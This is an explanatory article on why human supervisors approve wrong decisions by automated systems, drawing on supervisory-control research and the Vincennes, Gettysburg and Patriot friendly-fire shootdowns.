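# Why human supervisors approve wrong decisions by fast automated systems

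## What a human supervisor of an automated system does

A human supervisor of an automated system watches a machine do a job and can step in when it goes wrong. Human supervisors run nuclear power stations, sit at the controls of airliners on autopilot and operate missile batteries. More recently, people have begun to supervise AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent may show a permission prompt, which is a request for a person to approve its next action. Many of these machines work faster than a person can think. Armies and companies still keep supervisors in place to catch the machines' mistakes, but supervisors sometimes approve those mistakes.

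For example, an air-defence operator might be watching a console when a radar detects an aircraft. The screen shows the aircraft as a track, a symbol with a position, height, speed and heading. The aircraft has not answered an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, a radio signal to which a friendly aircraft should reply with a code. The computer labels the track hostile and recommends an engagement, which in military use means both the decision to fire on a target and the firing itself. The operator has less than a minute before the aircraft, if hostile, is close enough to attack. But if the label is wrong, an operator who approves the engagement will shoot down an airliner or commit fratricide, an attack on one's own or allied forces.

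### From doing the task to watching it

Engineers call this operator's job supervisory control. The operator sets goals for an automated system, watches it and intervenes, but does not carry out the task by hand. Much of the theory comes from Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT who started with space flight, according to *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army primer on air defence. A signal to a distant spacecraft takes minutes or hours, so nobody on the ground can steer it from moment to moment. Sheridan proposed that people on the ground choose the goals and a computer on board do the steering. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes the general case. The person sets the starting conditions, watches, and adjusts now and then, while the computer closes the control loop, meaning it senses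 the effect of each action and corrects for it without waiting for anybody.

Air defence adopted the same arrangement because of speed and cost. According to Hawley and colleagues, early gun crews found targets by eye and ear and fired at whatever threatened them. Long-range bombers and expensive missiles changed this in the 1950s. Commanders wanted the best-placed unit to fire one missile, or at most two, at each attacker, and they used computers to coordinate the firing. Later command systems recommended which unit should fire at which threat and could issue the orders automatically. In the early 1980s the designers of Patriot, the missile system that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, built part of this logic into the weapon.

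Sheridan listed five tasks that stay with the person: planning, teaching the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from what happened. For an air-defence operator, planning means choosing what to defend, and teaching means setting the computer's rules and operating mode. Both are normally finished before the track appears, and someone else may have done them. Learning comes afterwards, so in the minute available for a decision the operator can only monitor and intervene.

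### What automation leaves over

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what goes wrong with this job. It is about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can. They leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, along with the duty of taking over when the automation fails. These are the rare, hard cases, and the operator no longer handles the easy ones that used to provide practice.

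Bainbridge gave the example of moving a plant's output to a new level. An experienced operator does this smoothly with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth around the target. These skills fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a novice. Worse, the operator has to take over when the plant is already malfunctioning, which is when they need more skill than average and a lighter workload.

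Operators' knowledge also deteriorates, including their knowledge of what is happening right now. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An air-defence operator has less than a minute, and so depends on having followed the situation closely all along. Citing experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Hawley and colleagues, citing later work, call this "difficult", which is probably the safer word. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

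A computer that follows fully specified rules weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, so nobody can check in real time that it is following them correctly. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no clear basis for judging, which is why Bainbridge called the job "an impossible task".

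An air-defence operator cannot redo the computer's calculations but may still be able to check its decision, because the operator may know something the calculations left out, for instance that an airliner leaves a nearby airport at that hour. Hawley and colleagues make a similar distinction: people add little where rules settle everything, and more where the situation is unpredictable and ambiguous.

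Later laboratory work supports part of Bainbridge's case. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people controlling a changing process did best when the computer carried out the actions, as long as the automation worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse. Automating the choice between options lowered the workload and left people more aware of the situation. The effect of automation on the operator therefore depends on which part of the job the machine does.

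Bainbridge recommends a reliable automatic response, rather than a human supervisor, for failures that unfold within a few seconds. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she argues that they should not build the plant. For slower failures, she recommends that operators regularly control the system manually or practice on a simulator. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

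### Levels of automation, and what happens if nobody answers

Automation comes in degrees. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed the best-known scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater machines. The table follows a 1992 version of the scale by Sheridan, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce, and applies it to the air-defence console.

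| Level | What the computer does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Everything, by hand |
| 2 | Lists all the possible actions | Picks one and carries it out |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Picks one and carries it out |
| 4 | Recommends a single action | Follows it or not, by hand |
| 5 | Acts if the operator approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Acts after a set time unless the operator objects | Has that time to stop it |
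| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of the launch afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its program calls for it | May never hear of it |
| 10 | Acts entirely alone | Nothing |

Software at levels 2 to 4 is a decision-support system, which ranks, recommends or summarises for a person who formally decides. Level 5 is management by consent, in which the system acts only after a person approves. Level 6 is management by exception, in which the system acts unless a person stops it in time. Military writers often describe the human as "in the loop" at level 5 and "on the loop" at level 6, though many people use "in the loop" loosely for any system with a person somewhere in it. In a report on aviation automation, MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, describes the system as making the decision in both arrangements, with the human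 able to concur in the first and only to veto in the second.

The choice between management by consent and management by exception determines which mistake can happen when the operator fails to act. If the operator freezes or is looking at another track, a system under management by consent does not fire, and a real attacker gets through. Under management by exception, the system launches the missile, and if the track was an airliner, its passengers die.

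Management by consent also requires more supervisors. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, a study with experienced drone operators, found that one person could monitor the health of up to 15 drones but run the missions of no more than three. In earlier experiments that it reviews, one person could handle at most four or five vehicles under management by consent, and the limit rose sharply only under management by exception. Anyone who wants one person to handle many machines therefore always has a reason to move from approval to veto.

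Operators may not mind the help. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, an experiment on identifying targets in drone pictures, participants performed better and reported less stress and workload under the consent and veto arrangements than when they worked by hand or received only advice. Stress was slightly higher under veto than under consent, and one participant disliked "not having any control and just reviewing".

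A single number for how automated a system is can hide which functions are automated. According to MITRE, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers can automate four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The air-defence operator may have full control of the trigger and still depend on the machine for every earlier step, because a computer has collected the radar returns and labelled them "hostile". A rule that a human must make the final decision doesn't change those earlier steps.

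The scale also describes what a system permits better than what people do with it. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study the operators of complex plants, agree with the researcher Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. If an operator approves every request at level 5, the system in practice works like one at level 7 with a short delay.

### Names for misplaced reliance

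Rubber-stamping means approving a machine's output without a check that could have changed the outcome. Because most outputs are right, it usually does no harm and is hard to notice.

Psychologists distinguish automation bias from complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It can lead to a commission error, which is doing something wrong because the machine advised it, as when the operator fires on an airliner because of the label. It can also lead to an omission error, which is failing to act on a problem because the machine did not flag it. Complacency is watching an automated system less closely than its real error rate calls for. It concerns attention rather than the weight a person gives the output, so an operator can be alert and still defer to the system.

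Trust calibration is the match between how far a person relies on a system and how reliable it is in the situation at hand. Reliability can vary by situation, so a classifier that does well over open sea may do badly under a busy air route. Supervisors can also trust a system too little, so the researchers Lee and See, whom Hawley and colleagues cite, want designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than just more trust. Mode confusion is a supervisor's false belief about which setting the system is in, and so about what it will do next.

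### Four ways for the check to fail

After an accident it is tempting to write that the operator "trusted the machine too much". That covers only one of four different failures, each of which could end with the air-defence operator's missile hitting an airliner:

- Deferring to a wrong recommendation. The computer labels the airliner hostile, and the operator fires because of the label.
- Misreading correct data. The screen shows the aircraft climbing away, and the operator takes it to be diving.
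- Mistaking the system's mode. The operator believes that the system will wait for approval, when somebody has set it to fire unless stopped.
- Passing over a correct warning. The computer flags a match with a civil flight, and the operator dismisses the flag as one more false alarm.

Strictly speaking, an operator rubber-stamps the machine's decision only by deferring to a wrong recommendation. An operator who misreads a correct display has not followed what the machine showed, one who mistakes the mode may not have approved anything, and one who dismisses a correct warning has overruled the machine. These errors need different remedies. Teaching operators to be more sceptical of the computer should reduce deference, but it will not prevent them from misreading an altitude and may make them quicker to dismiss a correct warning.

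A single accident can involve more than one type of error. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The driver was watching a film and had ignored several correct warnings to keep hands on the wheel. Autopilot then failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver, who was not watching the road, made an omission error by failing to compensate.

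### What a real check needs

A person added to a machine to make up for a known weakness may not keep the strengths they were chosen for. That depends on whether they have time, independent information, competence and the authority to refuse. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law treats such arrangements, uses the term "the MABA-MABA trap" for the mistake of treating the pair as the sum of its parts. The name abbreviates "men are better at, machines are better at", after the lists that engineers have used since the 1950s to divide work between the two.

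A supervisor needs enough time to think as well as to press a button. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. A thorough check can take as much effort as the original task, which is a problem if the task was automated because nobody had time to do it. Even with plenty of time, people can fail to correct a system's errors. Kahn and colleagues recount how the UK Post Office, where no one had to decide in under a minute, relied on a faulty accounting system and wrongly prosecuted 736 of the people who ran its branches, despite substantial evidence that the system was at fault.

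Independent information means evidence that could contradict the machine. If the hostile label and the picture on the screen come from the same mistaken radar track, looking at the screen again will only confirm the label. A schedule of civil flights or a radio call to the aircraft could show that the label is wrong.

A competent supervisor knows how the machine should behave and where it tends to fail. Hawley and colleagues pass on the advice of the aviation researchers Wiener and Curry to train people on the manual task before the automated one, so that they have some basis for comparison. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

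A supervisor's authority starts with clarity about whether the person or the computer is responsible for an action, and Hawley and colleagues ask designers to specify this. A formal right to veto the system is not enough if using it is dangerous for the supervisor. An operator who holds fire and lets a bomber through will have to explain that decision alone, while one who fires on the system's recommendation can cite it as the reason.

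## Two shootdowns by Aegis cruisers, 1988 and 2024

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. On 22 December 2024 another American cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two American fighter jets over the Red Sea and destroyed one of them. Both ships carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and guides missiles to them, and on both ships the captain decided to fire. Misplaced faith in the computer does not explain the 1988 shootdown, because the computer had the right data and the crew misread it. In 2024 some of the equipment was faulty, and the people on watch did not know it.

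### What Aegis shows and what the crew decides

Aegis connects a long-range radar to computers that follow many aircraft at once, give each a track number and share the tracks with other ships over a data link. The crew use it from the combat information centre, a darkened room full of consoles. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the report of the inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, describes that room on the Vincennes most fully.

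The captain and the senior officers faced four screens, each 42 inches square, which showed tracks as symbols on a map. The screens could not show altitude in real time. To find it, someone had to select the track at a console and read the altitude from a small text display, among other numbers such as speed, range and IFF replies.

Aegis could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in endorsing the inquiry that this was still a matter for human judgement. The crew judged the type from the aircraft's flight path, radio replies, radar emissions and IFF (identification friend or foe) signals. Some IFF modes are only for military aircraft, but any aircraft can answer in Mode III, the civilian one. An operator could then type a label next to the aircraft's symbol on the large screen. The captain released the missiles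 by turning a key.

### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The Vincennes was already in a gun battle when the airliner took off. Iranian patrol boats had fired towards its helicopter, and at 06:43 Greenwich time the cruiser opened fire on the boats. Four minutes later Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airlines shared with the Iranian military. Its route to Dubai, inside a civil air corridor, ran almost directly over the cruiser.

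The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble around the 4 July holiday. When the new track crossed the coast, an operator classed it as unknown but assumed hostile.

At 06:50 the identification supervisor, who handled IFF, reported a military reply of a kind the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Another crew member typed "F-14" beside the symbol on the computer's large screen, where Captain William Rogers could see it from then on.

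A minute later the crew told their headquarters that they would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. The admiral in charge agreed but told the crew to warn the aircraft first. One officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. When the aircraft reached 20 miles, Rogers held fire.

Rogers was mostly occupied with the boats. One of the cruiser's two guns had jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, which threw books and loose equipment across the room. No one answered the radio warnings. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a Navy history of the incident, counts seven warnings on a military distress frequency, three on the civilian distress frequency and none on the air traffic control frequencies. Fogarty thought the pilot, busy climbing and talking to two control centres, was probably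 not listening to the civilian distress frequency.

Shortly before 06:54 the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed reports over the ship's internal voice circuit, began announcing that the aircraft was descending. Rogers ordered the launch within about half a minute. By then, according to Fogarty, Rogers had known of a possible air threat for three minutes and 40 seconds.

### True readings from the wrong aircraft

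The F-14 report began with a genuine signal. When the airliner took off, the identification supervisor selected its track and queried it by IFF. The query covered a patch of sky that did not follow the selected aircraft unless the operator moved it by hand. According to the U.S. Department of Defense inquiry, the supervisor left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. The supervisor attributed the reply to the airliner, but the main Aegis computer held only the correct civilian code for that track.

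A check that could have exposed the mistake also failed. According to Cox, the officer coordinating air defence had a sailor look up the airline schedule, and the sailor found no matching flight. The room was dark, Dubai and Bandar Abbas were in different time zones, and the flight was late.

The second mix-up involved the track number. Pieced together from Cox and the Fogarty inquiry, it went like this:

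1. The Vincennes picked up the airliner and reported it over the data link as track 4474.
2. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft as 4131.
3. The computer matched the two tracks and kept the number 4131. The information coordinator recalled that this happened while the airliner was still more than 30 miles off.
4. The computer gave 4474 to another aircraft, a US Navy jet descending towards a carrier over the Gulf of Oman.
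5. Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, and someone answered that it was descending at 450 knots.

The answer was true of the Navy jet. At that moment the airliner was climbing, at well under 400 knots.

The exchange in the last step comes from Cox, writing 30 years later. The released text of the inquiry does not mention it, and Fogarty found that no other aircraft had shared the number 4131. But someone could still have asked about the airliner using its old number, 4474, and the inquiry's timeline offers some support for Cox. At 06:52 an operator on the Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, but the ship's recordings never show it at either speed.

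Track 4474 disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator selected it, so Rogers probably asked and got his answer before the coordinator first reported falling altitude. If so, the answer may have made the officers more likely to believe those reports.

### A climb reported as a descent

The Vincennes recorded its radar data and the contents of its main computers on tape. The table, based on the U.S. Department of Defense inquiry, compares the recordings with what crew members told investigators.

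| Time | Distance | Recorded altitude | Recorded speed | What a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:50 | 34 miles | 6,160 ft | 334 knots | A military IFF reply |
| 06:52 | 20 miles | about 10,000 ft | 360 knots | Altitude starting to fall |
| 06:53 | 16 miles | 11,230 ft | 371 knots | 7,800 ft at 450 knots |
| 06:54 | 12 miles | 12,370 ft | 380 knots | 7,800 ft at 445 knots, descending |
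| Launch | 10 miles | 12,950 ft | 385 knots | 6,000 to 7,000 ft |

The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet. It had climbed all the way.

The consoles showed the correct figures, and some of the crew read them properly. The ship's radio warnings gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, a steady climb, while other operators told the captain it was diving.

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the discrepancy. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is certain of what is happening unconsciously distorts new information to fit. In their account, the coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking, expected it to descend, and so reported that it was descending.

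The two specialists arrived after the formal hearings had closed, and Fogarty wrote only that such distortion "may have" played a major role. Fogarty also offered simpler explanations. The coordinator may have mixed up altitude and range on the text display, or may have called out only the range, which listeners took for altitude. Anyone who heard "fifteen, fourteen, thirteen" as thousands of feet would have thought the aircraft was descending. These explanations are compatible with distortion, because a listener who expects an attack is more likely to hear falling numbers as a descent.

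The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed on the report of a descent as fact. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the inquiry, noted that the adviser could have seen the altitude increasing if he had glanced at the console directly in front of him. The adviser testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable and had no reason to doubt.

This is close to the opposite of automation bias. No one deferred to a wrong machine recommendation, and Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if the Aegis computer had been the only source of information. Of the four ways a check can fail, the Vincennes case is mainly a misreading of correct data. The IFF error also partly resembles mode confusion, because the supervisor was wrong about where the query was pointed.

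### Blaming the display and blaming the crew

Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action and found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information received. The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and did not answer would still have counted as a threat. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal" and issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser. The Secretary of Defense withdrew the letter at Crowe's urging.

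The U.S. Department of Defense accepted that the equipment could be improved. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the IFF query follow the selected track. Crowe suggested that the screens also show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he wanted vital data in one place so that officers wouldn't have to look back and forth. The Secretary of Defense approved these recommendations. Fogarty also asked the Navy to train crews with airliners mixed in among the attackers.

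A display showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending would have addressed the coordinator's error directly. But if Crowe was right that Rogers would have fired anyway, it would not have saved the airliner.

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, puts much of the blame on how the Navy bought and developed the software. Ding says contractors and senior procurement officials settled the design early and had weak ties to the sailors who would use it. Military users often can comment only during final testing, when it is too late to change anything basic. Ding argues that the system set the crew up to fail, but does not deny that they made errors. The Fogarty inquiry contains some evidence for this argument. The Navy had designed its tools for telling friend from foe mainly for the open ocean, not for a narrow gulf under busy air routes. The large screen also showed the 20-mile-wide air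 corridor as a single line, and Rogers considered it suspicious that the airliner was three or four miles off centre.

Other critics blame the crew, and above all the captain. Cox describes a ship with a reputation for aggression, nicknamed the "robo-cruiser". The Vincennes had followed the gunboats into Iranian waters against standing orders, which the Navy at first kept out of the public report. Film from on board shows cheering and shouting. Commander David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, was harsher still in a 1989 article. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*, he guessed that the crew wanted to prove Aegis in the Gulf and "hankered for the opportunity to show their stuff".

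Each side explains a different part of the accident. The captain's aggression helps explain why the ship was in a gunfight under an air corridor, and so why nobody senior was watching the airliner closely. It does not explain how a petty officer reported a climb as a dive. The display made that mistake harder to catch, but the adviser still had the right number on the nearest console.

### What the commander of the Sides did not say

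Carlson reached the right answer with less advanced equipment. He had his ship, the Sides, aim its missile radar at the aircraft. A fighter with a warning receiver would probably have reacted, but the aircraft did not. As Stars and Stripes (1989) reported from the article, Carlson judged it no threat because of its path and altitude, its lack of radar emissions, past experience, and the F-14's lack of any known ability to attack ships. His job was also easier because the Sides was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not flying straight at it.

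Carlson did not pass this judgement on because, according to Cox, he assumed that the Aegis radar on the Vincennes had a better picture. When he heard that the Vincennes meant to fire, he expressed disbelief aloud but did not ask the cruiser to check its IFF again.

Information also got lost on the Sides. Crew members told Fogarty's investigators that they had identified a civil flight and reported it to a more senior officer, who did not remember hearing the report. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, Carlson learned only after the shootdown that the ship's specialists had correctly identified the airliner's civil transponder.

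If anyone trusted the machine too much that morning, it was Carlson. He correctly assumed that Aegis had the better picture of the situation, but the people using it didn't understand the situation any better than he did.

### The Gettysburg's missing replies

The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the strike group around the carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which was fighting the Houthi movement in Yemen. The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation in December 2025. Its public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames poor joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people did not speak up firmly enough. Press reports quoting the investigation give more detail.

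The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier for only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). A shortage of tankers had cut a ten-day group exercise to two days. The cruiser took no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen, and its watch team did not understand when the jets would return or by what route.

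The equipment was also unreliable. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes weeks of trouble with IFF and with Link 16, the network over which American ships and jets share their positions. On the night of the shootdown, Link 16 went down for about three hours. The Houthis hit back sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend against drones and missiles. The reassignment surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called superiors to raise concerns.

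Then several things went wrong as the jets came home. A new watch took over in the combat information centre. A helicopter landed on the cruiser, so the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the launches. The radar on an airborne early-warning plane overhead was faulty too. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the Gettysburg's IFF malfunctioned and the new watch did not know. Observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

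The ship fired two missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time on 21 December (22 December in the Red Sea). The two crew members of the first jet saw a missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet. The ship tracked a third jet but did not fire at it.

### What "overly relying on technology" refers to

The Gettysburg's screens showed the jets as "unknown", when working equipment should have marked them as friendly. The watch team "believed them to be enemy anti-ship cruise missiles" during an attack by real missiles. The quoted passages include no mention of Aegis identifying the jets as missiles or recommending firing, so the identification seems to have been a human inference.

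AP reported that the investigation largely faulted sailors in the combat information centre for being poorly trained and "overly relying on technology". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) describes the fault as too much reliance on the accuracy of the information from the ship's equipment. Air Force Times is the most specific, quoting "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. "Overly relying on technology" therefore probably refers to how the crew interpreted a missing reply rather than to obeying a computer's advice.

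A missing IFF reply is strong evidence of a missile only if the equipment works. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a working IFF misses one friendly jet in a hundred, and that a missile never replies. Silence is then a hundred times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet. If faults hide half of the friendly replies, silence is only about twice as likely from a missile, and the crew should look for other evidence. The Gettysburg's watch seems to have treated its broken IFF as if it worked.

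In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes two things that would make this worse. He says the strike group's ships were to destroy anything not positively identified as friendly. Aegis also sends an encrypted IFF query before a launch and blocks the shot if it gets a friendly answer. A crew that knows this could take an unblocked launch as confirmation that the target is hostile.

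The case is closest to deferring to a wrong machine, but it does not fit that category neatly, or any of the other three, because the crew relied on a missing answer rather than a recommendation. They also passed over correct information. The investigators found that "multiple data points" should have shown them that the jets were friendly. Trust calibration describes the problem better than mode confusion, because the crew was wrong about whether the system worked, not about its setting. They relied on the IFF as if it were as dependable that night as it was supposed to be.

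### The verdict on the captain

The investigators called Hodges's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, they judged it wrong given "the totality of information available". They added that Hodges had low situational awareness and that the team could not help the captain regain it.

Fogarty had judged Rogers by a more lenient standard, the information Rogers had actually used. The 1988 decision would also look wrong if judged by everything available on the Vincennes, including the climbing altitude on the consoles, so the opposite verdicts don't show that Rogers had made the better decision.

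As with the Vincennes, some critics don't blame only the crew. Eyer wrote in early 2025, before the investigation came out, and relied on unnamed informants. According to Eyer, the Navy had delivered the cruiser's software with undisclosed faults that delayed IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and electronic-warfare reports. One operator reportedly recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the report got stuck in the computer. Eyer also faulted the ship for not following its own procedures.

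The official findings later supported part of this. According to TWZ, the investigators listed defects in IFF and in Link 16 position reporting. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem also affected other ships, and the Navy said it had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown.

The crew was partly responsible despite the faulty software, since they could have allowed for faults they knew about. The previous watch had not told the new one that the IFF was failing. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, investigators concluded that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown.

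Some of those people were on the carrier. The Navy runs air defence by what it calls command by negation, in which the cruiser acts on its own judgement unless the admiral or a deputy overrules it. This is management by exception, with people both acting and supervising. At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed that the supposed missiles were marked blue, meaning friendly, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times quotes the investigators' finding that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser fired its second missile within about a minute of the first.

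## The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three people aboard. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that was tracking the jet. The Patriot computers showed missile attacks that were not happening, and the crews believed them, whereas the crew of the Vincennes had misread a computer that held the right data.

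### How Patriot labels a track and fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers sit side by side at consoles. According to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student project at MIT (Bertuccelli, 2004), an officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage them, and an assistant helps identify them and fires the missile. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries.

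The computer labels each track by comparing how the object moves through the air with stored descriptions of different threats. It also takes into account whether the object answers an IFF (identification friend or foe) query. The screen then shows a symbol for the label, such as a ballistic missile, which a rocket boosts upwards before it falls on its target, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. The operators can select the track, query its IFF and open a page of flight data to see whether it is moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft.

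The next step depends on which of two modes the system is in, according to Hawley (2017) in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, or management by consent, the system fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, or management by exception, it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can still abort the missile in flight in both modes. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years by 2017.

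According to Hawley, Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where the sky is crowded and identification is harder. Its automatic mode also gives operators few points at which they can influence what the computer does. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use that mode.

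That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles because the process was too complex and fast for people to run step by step. The Army came home very pleased with Patriot and its automatic mode, probably more than the results justified. Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional investigation of Patriot's performance, says in CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* that the best evidence supported between two and four successful intercepts out of 44.

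### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the jet began descending towards the base. Its flight profile now matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's screen showed one heading straight for the battery. The crew queried the track by IFF and got no answer. They fired, and the missile hit the jet at just under 18,000 feet.

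The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot. Patriot's stored description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered many types from around the world. The inquiry thought the Army should have narrowed it to the missiles Iraq was known to have. The rules of engagement let the crew fire in self-defence at anything Patriot labelled an anti-radiation missile.

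The jet's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground crew had tested it before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. The Patriot battery was also missing the codes for Mode 1, a simpler IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought this made the accident more likely, although a complete power failure would presumably have disabled Mode 1 as well.

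The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had no data link to show what other radars could see. McCarthy's MIT thesis on the accident, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), argues that the radio relay was too slow to use during an apparent missile attack. The encrypted IFF signal was therefore the crew's only means of identifying the jet.

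The IFF query was also a weaker check than it looked. The computer had labelled the track a missile partly because there was no IFF reply, and the Ministry says a reply would have prevented the label. When the crew sent their query and got no reply, they learned almost nothing new.

The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007) says they had less than ten seconds, in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report on how the Army had handled the human side of the system. The two estimates may start from different moments. The difference matters because the inquiry thought that waiting would probably have saved the jet, since its path would have changed and the computer would have relabelled it. But the Army had trained its crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

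This is the clearest commission error of the cases so far. The inquiry describes the launch as the crew's decision. But Bertuccelli believed the system was in automatic mode in both shootdowns. If so, the crew's mistake was failing to stop a launch rather than ordering one.

US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. It attributed the misidentification to the jet's faulty IFF and found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British list explains the shootdown more convincingly. A single broken transponder should not be enough to get an aircraft identified as a missile, especially when it was following the published height and speed for its approach.

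### False missiles and the F/A-18

Before the invasion, Patriot crews were already seeing missiles on their screens that did not exist. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battalion, cites an internal Army report of the problem at a battery in Jordan. No one told the units in Kuwait, where Riggs watched crews react to false missiles and to friendly jets that appeared on the screen as missiles. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst into a command post and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said afterwards that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

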